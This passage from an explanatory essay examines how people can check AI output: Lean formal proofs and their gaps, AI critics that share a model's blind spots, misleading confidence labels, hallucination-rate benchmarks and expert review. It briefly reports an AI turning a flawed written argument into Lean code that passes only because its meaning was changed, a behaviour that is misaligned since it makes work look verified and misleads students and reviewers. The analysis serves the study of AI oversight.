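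Confirming the statement can be much harder when it relies on new definitions. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Stating the theorem alone takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that fit no general family. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's proof works.

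People can also assume that a Lean proof covers more than it does. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who only heard that a paper "comes with Lean code" might not know this.

The code also doesn't guarantee that the written proof accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a flawed argument into Lean can change the argument's meaning until it works. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to the written one. This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a student could learn a faulty argument from the written version.

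Translation can also uncover mistakes in proofs that specialists have worked with for decades. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy places where the published proofs of the classification needed repair or a different route, in addition to many minor errors.

In everyday work, the hardest part of formal checking may be writing the statement to be checked. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce could specify them, and a machine could then check the script. But the designer might have asked for a model that predicts departures with 90% accuracy, and the circular model would have met that requirement. Formal checking helps people who know what requirements a right answer must meet but can't judge how the AI reached it.

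### When one AI checks another

The agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem also reviewed one another's plans. Before trying to prove a statement, they usually had other agents check whether it was true, which caught several false ones early, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. In one case, an agent pointed out a mistake about denominators, and the agent that made it dropped its planned approach. These reviews saved work, but the final result didn't depend on the agents' judgement, because Lean checked every step.

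No tool like Lean can check whether a lease suits a tenant, so the tenant would have to rely on the critic. A critic may miss the same things as the AI it reviews, especially if both are copies of one model. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time and a critic catches 80% of its errors. Then 2% of the answers are wrong and unnoticed. If the critic misses half of the errors because it shares the misunderstanding behind them, and catches 80% of the rest, the figure is 6%. Four more critics with the same misunderstanding would reduce it only to 5%.

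Something like this may have happened in Ma and colleagues' study, where one participant's agents criticised one another's work but left the circular label in place. A critic from a different developer might be more likely to detect it, though models from different companies are trained on much of the same text.

A critic is more useful when users ask it for objections they can confirm, such as an input that makes a program fail. This protects them from false alarms, but not from errors the critic misses.

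### What a confidence label tells people

An AI could also warn people when it is unsure. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw a label or phrase indicating high or low confidence, which the researchers varied independently of whether the answer was right. Participants rated answers with high-confidence indicators 0.15 points more accurate than answers with low-confidence ones. Ratings of right and wrong answers also differed by about 0.15 points, so the indicator affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

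Participants saw only one answer each, so they had no chance to learn that the indicators were uninformative. A real chatbot's indicators might be more accurate, but users who can't check its answers would have trouble finding out.

The interviewees also disagreed about what a confidence of 85% means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that". An indicator meant to encourage checking where it was needed could therefore make this person less likely to check wrong answers given with high confidence.

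### Models that decline to answer

A model that doesn't know something can decline to answer, which protects even users who would never notice a mistake. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to measure how often models do this. The test asks difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and engineering, and instructs models to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the right answer to a question about the energy in coal coke is 24.8, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

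The test's "hallucination rate" is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

One measure is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October.

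The 59% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra leaves out every question the model gets right, so it doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. The current version of the test also uses 3,000 questions and allows no tools, whereas people often use chatbots that can search the web. Results vary between tests too. OpenAI's launch post for the earlier GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026), while Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model.

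A cautious model may achieve a low rate but also decline questions it would have got right. The table compares three models for which we can calculate the share of all questions they answered wrongly. We inferred the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 from its overall score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. For the last two columns, we assume that a right answer is worth 100 to the user, using a wrong one is worth −500, and everything else is worth nothing.

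| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Average value if the user catches no errors | Average value if the user catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 38 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 35 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | About 65% | About 17% | −21 | 48 |

The user who catches no errors does best with the most cautious model, even though it gives the fewest right answers. The user who catches most errors does slightly better with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Gemini 4 Argon, because they can discard most of Claude Opus 5.5's wrong answers and keep its extra right ones. If the penalty for using a wrong answer were only 100, Claude Opus 5.5 would be slightly better than Gemini 4 Argon even for the first user (48 compared with 46).

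The people who would benefit most from a cautious model may not choose it, because they see how often a model declines to answer but not how often it misleads them. Jackson and colleagues note that most benchmarks also reward guessing, because a guess, unlike a refusal, is sometimes right. Their own index subtracts a point for each wrong answer. A developer can train a model with a similar penalty, but only on questions that somebody knows the answer to.

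### Bringing in someone who can judge

When a model declines to answer or sounds unsure, the user can ask a specialist. Suppose 100 of an AI's 1,000 answers are wrong, and it marks 200 as uncertain, including 60 of the wrong ones. A specialist who examines those 200 and catches 80% of the errors will find 48. If the same specialist examined 200 answers chosen at random, they would find only 16. Jain and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they used people's verdicts only where their AI fact-checker was least confident.

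The other 40 errors, which the AI presented with confidence, would reach the user unreviewed. Relying on users to refer these to a specialist won't help much, because they would have to suspect a mistake first. An employer could instead require review whenever the stakes are high or people work outside their field.

A rule based on job titles would let the senior engineer who was new to Rust go without a reviewer. A better rule might require people to say, before they see the result, what would make them reject it. Those who can't think of anything would need a reviewer. This rule would also miss some people who need one, such as the designer, who could have answered "low accuracy".

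Reviewers also have limited time. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has about 3,000 open proposals for additions, more than 600 of them in active review, according to The Next Web. It does not accept reviews by AI, and its reviewers are reluctant to read AI-generated code because most of it is poor. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is correct, but it can't enter the library in its current form. Even after a machine confirms that a proof works, people still decide whether its definitions and structure are good enough for others to build on.

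Specialists can correct more answers by rating them for training than by reviewing them one at a time. In the earlier example, a developer with 1,000 ratings from patients would need about 360 from experts for correct answers about medicines to be preferred overall. If each expert's rating counted five times as much as a patient's, about 72 expert ratings would be enough, though a sample that small would be less reliable.

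For independent raters choosing between two answers, the best weight for each rater is ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the rater's probability of choosing the right one. In the example, this gives a weight of 1.8 to an expert (*q* = 0.86), 0 to someone who guesses at random, and −0.5 to a patient (*q* = 0.37). A patient's preference for an answer would therefore count as evidence against it. This makes sense only for pairs like those in the example, in which the wrong answer is more convincing. If the right answer is also better written, patients will tend to choose it, and a negative weight would count against it. It would be safer to ignore patients' ratings when judging accuracy and use them to judge clarity.

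A developer could estimate *q* by giving raters pairs for which specialists have already established the right answer. Twenty pairs would usually be enough to distinguish the expert, who would get about 17 right, from the patient, who would get about 7. The pairs have to come from the subject being rated, because a cardiologist may be no better than anyone else at rating advice about leases.

Testing raters individually is practical when they are paid, but few ordinary users rate enough answers for that. A developer could instead pool users' ratings by subject and test those. If doctors checked 200 answers about medicines that users had liked and 200 that they had disliked, and found errors equally often in both groups, the developer would know not to use those ratings as a measure of accuracy.

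### When there is no test, source or expert

For some questions, none of these methods work. A shop owner who asks whether to open a second branch can't test the answer beforehand, and can't learn from any source or specialist whether customers will come. Fok and Weld think that for most tasks, people can't easily verify the AI's answer, whatever explanation it gives.

Parts of the answer may still be easy to check, such as the rent, the tax rate and the number of people who live nearby. They are worth checking because a mistake in the rent could ruin the plan. But if they are all right, the owner may also become more confident in the sales forecast, which nobody has checked.

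The owner could at least limit the loss from a bad answer by renting a market stall in the new area for a month before signing a ten-year lease. If they write down the AI's forecast first, they can compare it with what they sell, which would give some evidence of its accuracy. Someone deciding whether to have an irreversible operation can't run a small trial like this first.
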